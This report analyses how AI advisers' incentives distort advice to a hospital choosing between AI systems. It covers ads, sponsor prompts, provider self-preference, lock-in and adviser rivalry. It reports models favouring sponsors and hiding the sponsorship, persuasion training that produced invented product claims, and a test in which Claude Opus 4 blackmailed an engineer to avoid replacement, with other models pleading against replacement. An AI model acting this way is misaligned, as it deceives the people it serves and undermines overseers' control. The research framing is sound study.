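Random checks are much better at exposing a report that is inaccurate throughout. If 30% of the claims were false, as in the most persuasive political conversations, the chance of 20 checks finding no false claims would be about 1 in 2,000. Finding no errors in the sample is therefore good evidence that the report is mostly accurate, but weak evidence that it contains no serious error.

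The reviewer can do better by checking the claims that matter most. If the recommendation depends on 40 of the 200 claims and the false ones are among them, checking 20 of those 40 brings the chance of missing every false claim back down to 2%. She would need to work out for herself which 40 those are, because A's summary may draw attention to others.

### How people check AI-written text

Faced with 180 unchecked claims, the reviewer may well ask an AI system to check them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, suggests that this can go wrong. It found that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied on the chatbot too much. Some participants who trusted chatbots highly asked the same chatbot that had given them the information instead of looking at outside sources. People also agreed more often with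 a warm chatbot, specifically when it was wrong.

In the hospital, this would mean asking A to check its own report. A might correct some slips, but if it had misread a trial, it could easily misread it again. A different model would provide a more independent check, though it may share some of A's sources and errors.

Frequent help from AI may also make people worse at checking information on their own. *Althea* (2026), a study of an AI fact-checking system, cites an experiment by Rani and colleagues in which talking to a persuasive AI about whether news was true immediately made people more accurate. Four weeks later, they were significantly worse at spotting false news without help. If reviewers react the same way, the staff of a hospital that used AI to check several purchases might become less able to notice when the AI was wrong.

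None of this evidence comes from people reviewing a purchase for their employer. Such reviewers may be more careful because they have to answer for the result, and they can share the work. Five reviewers who each checked 20 different claims would cover half of A's report and have only a 3% chance of missing all five false claims. If each picked 20 at random without consulting the others, the chance would rise to 7%. Either way, at 15 minutes a claim, checking would take 25 hours of hospital staff time for a report that A had written in minutes.

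## What providers, models and buyers stand to gain

A hospital that can check only some of A's claims could first check those where a mistake would benefit someone. An adviser has a conflict of interest when it, or whoever controls it, gains from advice that is worse for the user. A's provider may profit, A's training may have rewarded persuasion, and the procurement manager may have personal reasons to prefer one system.

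### How providers earn money

How a provider charges determines which of A's answers to be wary of. Suppose the hospital pays a flat subscription of £100,000 a year. The provider loses all of it if the hospital follows A's advice to move to B, but gains nothing if the hospital uses A for more letters. If the provider charges by the amount of text A processes, it also gains when A recommends AI for routine letters that a template could handle. A provider that sells data storage or software tools gains when A recommends them, and models from several providers tend to build their own company's services into software. Advertising extends the conflict of interest to any subject on which a sponsor has something to sell. Some of these gains come later, as when a provider offers governments a low introductory price and hopes to earn the money back.

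Providers also lose business if customers discover that the advice was bad. Suppose misleading the manager would raise the chance of renewal by 10 percentage points, and a renewal is worth £150,000 in profit. The expected gain is £15,000. If discovery would cost the provider £1 million in other contracts, misleading the manager pays only if the chance of discovery is below 1.5%. One manager may well not notice, just as most readers in the eBook experiment didn't. But a provider whose model misled thousands of customers in the same way would run a much higher risk, because a single customer or researcher could expose it.

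### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see them, while users on the more expensive personal plans and the business and education plans do not. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. It labels them, separates them from the answer and does not show them near subjects such as health or politics. It also promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system, which was available in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

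A separate model chooses ChatGPT's ads, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. The model first assesses whether an ad would be useful to the user, and only then what it is worth to the advertiser. This description comes from OpenAI's own staff.

Other companies have made different choices about advertising. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google had put ads in the AI-written summaries in its search results, but not in its Gemini app. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), Microsoft has ad formats for its Copilot assistant, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its apps. Anthropic mocked OpenAI's plans in its first Super Bowl campaign (insider.gr, *OpenAI*).

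A manager who consults ChatGPT through the hospital's business account should therefore see no ads, but might see one for business software below the answer when asking the same question on a free account at home. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists choosing software for a business among the uses of ChatGPT. OpenAI has also launched Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad can chat with an AI agent that draws on information chosen by the advertiser, and at least knows that the agent has a sponsor.

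OpenAI has promised that advertisers can buy space near an answer but cannot change it. Under the system proposed in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), advertisers would change the answer itself, by bidding to strengthen the parts of a model that make it recommend their brand. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that the model finish its answer first and then insert labelled ads that the provider has already approved. In the paper's survey of 48 people, 64.6% found ads in chatbot responses unacceptable and 4.2% found them acceptable.

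Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI executive, said the company would protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue. That promise may become harder to keep as its ad business grows. OpenAI's ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026, and AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* gives its goal as $100 billion by 2030. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* responded to Jacobson's statement by listing earlier promises from technology companies that had not lasted.

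Advertising can also affect customers who never see an ad. Ji and colleagues built a mathematical model of a single provider that sets the quality of answers, the amount of advertising and the price of each plan. In the model, ads make answers less useful, for instance by slanting a comparison or reducing users' trust. Advertising pays for a basic service for some people who would otherwise get nothing useful. It also makes the middle plans a worse alternative to the ad-free plan, so the provider can charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it. A moderate limit on advertising can leave users better off overall than either a ban or no limit. Competition between providers, which the model leaves out, might prevent some of these effects.

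### Models told to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a company asks a model to promote its sponsors. They had 23 models act as travel assistants on a flight-booking website. In the system prompt, they asked the model to prioritise three randomly chosen airlines but left it free to recommend others. Sponsored flights cost nearly twice as much as the alternatives.

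The tests covered seven ways a model could put the company ahead of the user. It could recommend the more expensive product, interrupt a purchase to suggest it, describe it too favourably, leave out the sponsorship, or leave out a drawback such as the price. It could also send the user to a paid service for something it could do itself, or recommend a harmful product. In the last two tests, the prompt told models to promote the sponsor only when the user's benefit required it. The user in the paid-service test wanted help with a mathematics problem. In the harmful-product test, the user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small loans at very high cost.

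| Model | Recommended the more expensive flight | Suggested it to users who had chosen another | Did so without disclosing the sponsorship | Promoted an unneeded study service | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | Unclear | 98% | 25% | 0–1% |

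The paper's text and tables disagree on some figures. The most serious disagreement is over how often Claude suggested the sponsored flight unasked, with figures ranging from 28% to 90%. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

No model did well on every test. GPT-5.1 never promoted the study service, but usually suggested a payday lender. Claude almost never suggested a lender, but it hardly ever said that a sponsored flight it brought up was sponsored. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but Grok described the sponsored flight more favourably in about 95% of the replies that mentioned it.

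The models also took account of who was asking. On average, they recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of users whose job suggested wealth, such as a neurosurgeon, and to 49% of poorer users. To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission in dollars

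α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is how much it responds to the burden on the user, and γ is how much it responds to the company's earnings. Most models had a substantial α and a positive β, but γ was less consistent and often close to zero. These models seem to have followed the request to favour sponsors without calculating how much the company would earn. However, some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have raised the rate.

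The prompt in this experiment came from a booking company, and the sponsors sold flights. A company that resells an AI system could presumably write a similar prompt favouring that system, but the experiment didn't test this. Telling models to act only in the customer's interest made many of them recommend the sponsored flight less, though GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it over 90% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated the experiments on twelve models, found that a short request from the user removed the effect, except for harmful products.

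### Training that rewards persuasion

Training may reward a model for making a sale, even though the model receives no commission. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such rewards make models less honest even when they are instructed to be truthful. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract engagement on social media.

In the sales task, the model read the description of an electronics product on Amazon and wrote competing pitches. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different profiles, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the customers' comments, which could teach it why a pitch had worked.

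The trained and untrained models then competed over 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked their pitches against the product descriptions. The other two tasks worked the same way, with candidates' biographies and news articles in place of product descriptions.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above the 50% of contests that a model would win against an equal. The increases in deception are relative to rates that were mostly low to begin with. The sales and vote figures also combine results from different training runs, so the 14.0% increase did not occur in the run that gained 6.3%. These are the results for text feedback alone:

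| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

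The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing in the first row amounts to about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o ran the check three times, and the trained and untrained models had the same rate in two of those runs, so the increase may be noise. Llama's social media posts became more accurate after training.

El and Zou got better evidence on sales when they repeated the experiment with simulated customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of personal profiles. After training with text feedback, Llama's rate of misleading pitches rose from 2.4% to 3.6%, and every run had a higher rate than any run before training. But election disinformation did not increase on average with this second audience. Training for persuasion can evidently make a model less truthful, but how much depends on the model, the task and the audience.

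In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch praised its "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it praised its soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not penalise invented details.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of descriptions that the Llama model wrote before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people. But these people could not catch invented claims either. Someone who buys the watch case will notice that it isn't silicone and may return it, so training on real sales and returns might discourage such claims. This would work less well for discharge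 summaries, because hospitals rarely find out which ones were wrong. In the earlier experiment on training with human approval, models learned to mislead real evaluators who had trouble checking the models' answers.

Training A on contract renewals could create similar pressure. When El and Zou tried to train a GPT model through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell.

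### Buyers' private motives

The manager who chooses between A and B bears few of the consequences. Errors in letters harm patients and create extra work for family doctors, while the £60,000 cost of switching comes out of this year's budget. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting for others has interests of their own.

Suppose the manager's performance review is in March and B would take eight months to install. Renewing A's contract gives the manager something to show by then, even though B would prevent 300 faulty letters a year. Renewal also takes much less work than moving records and retraining staff, and accepting A's report as it stands saves 25 hours of checking. A manager who wants credit for innovation may instead prefer B because it is new, or buy an AI system when the hospital doesn't need one.

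Fear of blame makes people more likely to follow advice, whichever system it favours. If patients come to harm after the manager follows A's recommendation, the manager can cite a sixty-page report in defence, but a manager who rejects A's advice will have to explain why if B fails.

A could appeal to any of these motives without saying anything false. Some appeals would be legitimate, since the hospital also benefits when its staff save time, but protection from blame benefits only the manager. One test of legitimacy is whether the manager would be comfortable reading the argument aloud to the committee.

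There is very little evidence that AI systems exploit such motives unprompted. Models in the eBook experiment appealed to readers' tastes, but the researchers had told them to persuade, and the readers were choosing for themselves, not for an employer. The models Wu and colleagues tested adapted to users' wealth, but they had been instructed to favour sponsors. In Anthropic's replacement test, Claude Opus 4 exploited an engineer's private interest without being told to, but it did so through blackmail, which is very different from reminding a manager that renewal would be less trouble.

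Ordinary sycophancy seems a more likely route. If the manager mentions dreading another software migration, A may give reasons to stay even if it isn't trying to keep the contract.

An experiment could test for both sycophancy and self-promotion. Researchers could give a model a case where B is clearly better for the hospital, and mention in only half the conversations that the manager's promotion depends on avoiding disruption this year. They would run the test once with the model as A and once with it as an outsider with no stake. If mentioning the promotion made the model recommend A more often in both roles, the likely cause would be sycophancy. A larger effect when the model was A would suggest that it was using the manager's motive to promote itself.

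## How an early choice makes later ones hard to reverse

A hospital manager who renews the contract for system A avoids migrating to another system, but each year of using A tends to make a later migration bigger. A switching cost is the money, work or loss of attachment involved in moving from one system to another. Lock-in means staying with a system because switching costs are too high, even when a rival is better.

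Suppose the hospital values the 300 faulty letters that system B would prevent at £40,000 a year, and plans three years ahead. B is then worth £120,000 more than A. Switching costs £60,000 at first, so the hospital would come out £60,000 ahead. During the next year, however, it builds more and more on A:

| What the hospital adds | Extra cost of leaving | Total cost of switching | Gain from switching over three years |
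|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Software connecting A to patient records | £35,000 | £95,000 | £25,000 |
| Translation of letters by a service from A's provider | £25,000 | £120,000 | £0 |
| Templates and staff routines designed around A | £30,000 | £150,000 | −£30,000 |

In general, switching is worthwhile if the rival's yearly advantage multiplied by the number of years exceeds the switching cost. By the end of the year, B's total advantage no longer exceeds that cost, so the hospital is right to refuse B even though B is still the better system. This differs from the sunk-cost error because the hospital would still have to spend the £150,000. A longer plan could change the answer, since B's advantage over four years would be worth £160,000.

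A's provider also gains bargaining power. At the start of the year, it would have had to cut A's price by £20,000 a year to match B. At the end, it could raise the price by almost £10,000 a year and still keep the customer.

Each addition may look sensible by itself. If the translation service costs £3,000 a year less than an independent one, it saves £9,000 over three years but adds £25,000 to the cost of leaving. That is a good bargain only if the chance that the hospital will want to leave is below 36%. The person who orders translations probably won't do this calculation, and A is unlikely to mention it unless asked.

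### Increasing returns

Switching costs come from a customer's own past choices. Other customers' choices can matter too, if a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of how this effect can lead a market to settle on one technology, partly by chance.

A version of his model with hospitals works as follows. Hospitals choose between A and B one after another, in random order. Half of them have needs that suit A better and half have needs that suit B better, and in each case the better fit is worth £20,000 a year. Every hospital that already uses a system also makes it worth £1,000 a year more to the next one, because there are more shared templates, more experienced staff to hire and more tested connections to other software. A hospital that suits B will still choose A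 if

£1,000 × (number of A's users − number of B's users) > £20,000,

which happens once A leads by more than 20 hospitals. Until then, the lead moves up and down at random, as it would if each choice were a coin toss. Sooner or later, one system gets more than 20 ahead. Every later hospital then chooses that system, which increases its lead further.

Nobody can predict the winner from product quality, because in this example the products are equally good on average. The result is also hard to undo. If A leads by 40 hospitals and B then becomes worth £5,000 a year more to every customer, new customers will still choose A. Without increasing returns, each system would keep about half the market.

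Influence on early customers therefore matters more than the same influence later. If A's slanted advice won it a few extra hospitals while the two systems were level, that could be enough to make later hospitals choose A, even if A gave them fair advice. In the model, providers also have a reason to sell at a loss early on. It is uncertain how well the model describes the market for AI systems. Economists have long disputed how often markets get stuck with a worse product, and a new AI system that is much better than the leader could overcome a large lead.

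### Software that favours its provider

When A writes the software that connects it to patient records, it may also choose where to store the letters, how staff log in and which service translates the text. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, a paper by researchers at the universities of Zurich and Mannheim, measures what it calls vertical integration bias, a model's preference for its own provider's services. The researchers wrote 20 programming scenarios for which several providers offer comparable services, such as file storage, logins and speech recognition. Some involved choosing an AI system, such as the hosted language model a program should use.

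The study compared ten models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba with three control models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no known ties to any of the services. It counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because of the two companies' partnership. The controls are necessary because there are some services that every model chooses often. In a scenario about sending messages between programs, for example, Amazon's models used Amazon's service and all the others used Google's. Google's models chose Google's service no more often than the controls did, so only Amazon's models showed a bias.

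For each scenario, the researchers took the share of a model's programs that used its own provider's services and subtracted the share of the controls' programs that used those same services. They then averaged the differences:

bias = Σ wₛ × (pₛ − cₛ)

Here pₛ is the model's share in scenario s, cₛ is the controls' share, and wₛ is the proportion of the model's programs that came from that scenario. A program that used two providers counted as half for each. Suppose a Google model used Google's services in 70% of its programs in one scenario and 50% in another, the controls did so in 60% and 20%, and the two scenarios had equal weight. The differences would be 10 and 30 percentage points, so the bias would be 20 points.

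The ten models first wrote single pieces of code from a prompt, and six showed a statistically significant bias towards their own provider. Seven of the ten then worked as agents to build whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a program. All seven favoured their own provider, and the bias was significantly larger than before in every model except one of IBM's.

| Model | Bias in single pieces of code (percentage points) | Bias in whole repositories (percentage points) |
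|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Below zero | 16.3 |

When writing single pieces of code, Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services less often than the controls did, but when building repositories it used them more often. A hospital that tested a model only on small tasks could therefore miss a bias that appears in larger ones.

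Showing the models a list of the alternatives did not reliably reduce their bias. In the repository task, Nova Pro's bias fell from 51.0 to 10.6 points and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 22.8 to 13.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13.1 to 19.6.

Each repository also contained four later files whose tasks did not depend on the service chosen in the first file. For example, a program that began by sending messages might later have to translate text or check it for offensive content. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the services in these later files. For GPT-5.4 Mini and its provider's services, the figure was 79.3%.

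These percentages do not show how much the first choice influenced the later ones, because the researchers did not subtract a figure for the controls. A model that usually chooses Google's services would use them in many of the later files anyway. The result for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is stronger evidence of influence, because the model chose Alibaba in the first file only 4.5% of the time, but when it did, Alibaba's services made up 77.8% of those in the later files. Even that could partly reflect a few scenarios in which Alibaba suited every file. Staying with one provider can also be reasonable, since the customer then has one bill and one set of logins to manage.

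The study measured what the models wrote, not why, and the paper warns against reading the results as evidence of intent. A hospital that keeps its letters in Google's storage can often still use a rival model with that storage. The bias mainly makes it more expensive to leave the provider altogether.

### Recommendations of established brands

Models may also help established companies they have no connection with. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a choice among ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When all ten had the same price, rating, reviews and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. A model with no preference would have picked it about 10% of the time.

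This preference was easy to overcome. Chu and Hou estimated that the models would recommend an invented brand over the real one half the time if its rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. When the invented brand was clearly better, the models recommended the real one in under 5% of cases. Claude Sonnet favored the real brand the most. At the smallest rating advantage tested, Claude recommended the invented brand 22% of the time, compared with 83% for Gemini 3 Flash and 92% for GPT-4o-mini. Results for USB cables and batteries were similar overall.

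A new company can thus compete if it has evidence of quality, but older companies may have more of it. Having 1.6 times as many reviews was also enough to win half the time, and established products usually have more reviews. A model that goes by review counts will tend to recommend what people already buy, which leads to more sales and more reviews. This would be another case of increasing returns, partly driven by the model's advice.

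Made-up evidence also worked. With everything else equal, adding claims such as one about a fictitious clinical trial to an invented brand's description won it the recommendation 73% of the time. When one invented brand's description included such claims, the real brand's share fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine did, the real brand's share recovered to 94%, presumably because the claims no longer set any one brand apart.

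*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on real brands, using more natural questions. The 2,070 questions covered ten subjects, such as laptops, hotels and universities, and were written from the point of view of customers with different priorities. On average, each model's favourite in a subject was among its top five recommendations in 70 to 76% of answers. Tesla, for instance, appeared in about 90% of each model's answers on electric cars. GPT and Gemini also recommended American companies more than the researchers thought those companies' position in the world market justified.

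Some of this may be good advice, since a leading product can deserve a place among five suggestions for most customers. The researchers ran the tests in March 2025, so the models are old, and neither study included AI systems among the products. Still, both suggest what might happen when an employee asks a chatbot which discharge-letter systems to consider. If B is new and has published no error rates, the chatbot has little evidence to weigh against A's familiar name, but that name may matter very little if B has published them and the chatbot finds them.

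### Introductory prices for governments

Providers can also win early customers by charging them almost nothing. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, arranged several such offers through its OneGov programme. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Nine days later, GSA (2025) announced that Google would charge $0.47 per agency for its AI tools. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for ChatGPT. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

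Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement at George Washington University, warned that the low prices hid later costs. She thought agencies might not be technically tied to one product, but that their staff had already formed habits that would be hard to break. US procurement rules include a warning that a supplier may price below cost to win a contract and then take advantage of the customer's dependence at renewal. Tillipman advised agencies to agree on later prices while they could still walk away. The three providers' public terms left later prices largely unspecified. Google's required customers to renew at a price per user but didn't state that price, and Anthropic's gave no renewal price.

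Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) similarly argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that investors' money lets large AI companies charge businesses less than their products cost to provide while those businesses are choosing their first suppliers. Switching costs then make it hard for these customers to leave when the true costs become visible or better alternatives appear.

The offers to the US government have begun to end. In August 2026, a GSA official said that prices would "eventually increase" (FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*). Since 1 October, under the agreement announced by GSA (2026), agencies have paid OpenAI by the amount of text they process, at half the normal rate. OpenAI waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, which would have cost $1.8 million a year for 10,000 staff (FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic replaced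 its $1 offer with a 40% discount on usage (FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its $0.47 offer twice, most recently until 28 February 2027 (FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

Prices rose, as Tillipman expected, but this does not show that agencies are locked in. They may be paying more because the tools are worth it. The new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic require no minimum spending, and three providers still offer discounts, which they would have less reason to do if no agency could leave. But payment by usage makes costs hard to predict, and the more an agency's staff rely on a tool, the more the agency pays. Better evidence of lock-in would be if most agencies that found a cheaper or more accurate system kept their current one and gave the cost of switching as the reason.

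### Memory, routines and a forced change of supplier

Much of what keeps an organisation with an AI system builds up through use, without a purchase. After two years, A may have stored hundreds of corrections from doctors, such as one consultant's preference for short letters. Staff will have learned which requests it handles badly and how to word the others. They would lose some of this by moving to B, so B would seem worse in its first months even if it made fewer errors. Tillipman said that she "would weep" if she had to delete the Claude account that holds her projects. If an organisation takes a familiar tool away, staff may also carry on using it privately. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

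The cost of switching depends a lot on whether customers can take their information with them. Stored corrections are often ordinary sentences, which a rival model can read if the first provider lets customers export them. AI may also reduce some switching costs, because a coding agent could rewrite the hospital's connecting software for much less than £35,000. Doctors would take longer to change their habits and trust a new system.

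US agencies had to reverse such a choice in 2026. In February, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to remove restrictions on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been using the products for coding, mostly through Claude Code. They moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and were trying out xAI's Grok. A spokesman told FedScoop that the switch had "proceeded easily" (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*).

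The Treasury did not say how much the switch cost. Its engineers must have spent some time learning the new tools, and a department carrying out a presidential order has reason to describe the change as painless. But the account is plausible, because coding agents are among the easier AI systems to replace. The customer keeps the code, and a different agent can open the same files the next day.

The same order could be a minor nuisance for one agency and a serious problem for another, depending on how each had built its tools. The State Department's internal chatbot already ran on several models, so it could drop Claude and keep the rest. NASA had one chatbot that used Claude and was planning another, and it was unclear whether either had a model to fall back on.

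Leaving a provider was not permanent either. Anthropic signed a new agreement with GSA in October, and says that use of Claude in federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). All of this is evidence about what happens when an organisation has no choice. It is weaker evidence about whether the Treasury would have moved voluntarily to a slightly better product, a move that switching costs usually prevent.

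### Attachment to GPT-4o

People can also become attached to a particular model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, though in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

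For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the first removal of GPT-4o. About 13% of the posts described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks. One user called losing it without notice a huge blow to their creative business. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 6% expressed both dependence and attachment.

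Few of these users talked about moving to a competitor. Lai's explanation is that they saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so no rival could replace it. One user wrote of their companion, Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai draws on an older distinction between exit (leaving a service that has got worse) and voice (staying and complaining). People who feel that they cannot leave are more likely to complain. Complaints about users' rights also appeared in 52% of posts that described the change as "forced" on users, compared with about 15% of the others, although only 31 posts described the change this way.

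The posts came from 381 accounts, so they represent committed protesters rather than ChatGPT's users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a larger study of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts, and only 2.3% of the interpretable ones were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the user's relationship with the model, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent.

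Many protesters believed that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They ran 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated system scored the replies. Average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

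This is fairly weak evidence that the protesters were wrong. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were not the main models that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The scoring system is a product of the first author's company, and nobody compared its scores with human ratings. All three models also scored close to the maximum, so any difference between them would be hard to detect. And people may have missed something the scores do not measure, such as GPT-4o's tone or its familiarity. OpenAI said the complaints had led it to change the personality of later models.

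Whatever the users missed, their attachment made it harder for them to switch. It also worked against OpenAI, because the replacement they didn't want was its own newer product. Staff at the hospital might resist a new version of A for the same reasons they would resist B.

The protests show that users can pressure a provider into keeping a model, at least for six months. They do not show that GPT-4o tried to bring this about, because Lai and Wu studied what users posted in public, not what GPT-4o had told them in private. Its warmth could have come from training on users' approval, which would make people fond of a model even if it had no goal of staying in use. In tests, other models have pleaded against being replaced, but that is not evidence about GPT-4o's conversations with its users.

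Even a plea from GPT-4o would be hard to interpret. OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5, and a user could just as easily have asked it to write a protest post. Either text would reflect the request more than any aim of the model's. To find out whether GPT-4o recruited its defenders, researchers would need records of conversations in which nobody had asked it to help with the campaign. They could then check whether it urged people to protest, and whether it did so more often when it had information about its retirement.

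## What happens when rival AI systems advise the same person

Before the hospital signs a contract that would be hard to leave, it can ask system B to respond to system A's advice. Each provider gains if its own system is chosen, so each has a reason to make its system point out what the other left out. Courts rely on a similar rivalry between prosecution and defence. Economists have worked out when such rivalry should bring out the truth, and recent experiments have tested how well it works between AI systems.

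### One adviser with a stake in the answer

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an adviser can sway a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the adviser wants. Its example is a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the same numbers work for the hospital.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that A is the better system, and will adopt A if that chance reaches 50%. Without advice, the hospital chooses B and is right 70% of the time. A's provider then supplies an adviser that always recommends A when A is better, and also recommends A in 3/7 of the cases where A is worse. In all other cases it recommends B. The manager knows this rule. The probability that the adviser recommends A is

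0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

When it does, the chance that A is better is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for the manager to adopt A. The hospital therefore adopts A 60% of the time, although A is better only 30% of the time and the manager knows this.

The hospital chooses correctly 70% of the time with or without this advice. With it, the hospital is right whenever A is better (30% of the time) and whenever the adviser recommends B (0.7 × 4/7 = 40% of the time). With an honest adviser, it would choose correctly every time.

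The trick works because the manager's decision changes only at the 50% threshold. Raising the manager's estimate from 30% to 50% wins A the contract, while lowering it from 30% to 0 doesn't hurt A, since the hospital would have chosen B anyway. If the adviser recommended A in more than 3/7 of the cases where A was worse, a recommendation would leave the manager's estimate below 50%, and the manager would ignore the advice.

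In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the adviser chooses what to investigate but has to report the result truthfully. A's provider could get the same effect by running a pilot study on fairly easy patients. A would always pass if it was the better system, and would pass 3/7 of the time if it was not.

A biased adviser can be of some use when the user has several questions to answer. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied a user who wants to answer a list of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI adviser that benefits from every "yes". The questions might be whether A beats B on accuracy or on speed. They proved that the adviser's best strategy can at most halve the mistakes the user would expect to make without advice, and that it doesn't reduce them at all if the answers are statistically independent.

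### Adding a rival

Suppose B's provider also offers an adviser, which gains whenever the hospital chooses B. A's adviser has just recommended A, and the manager now thinks there is a 50% chance that A is the better system. If B's adviser does nothing, A gets the contract. B's adviser will therefore show the manager which system is better, because B then wins in half of these cases.

The same reasoning applies to any other estimate. Let p be the manager's probability that A is better.

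- If p is 0.5 or more, the hospital is about to adopt A. By revealing the truth, B's adviser raises B's chance of winning from 0 to 1 − p.
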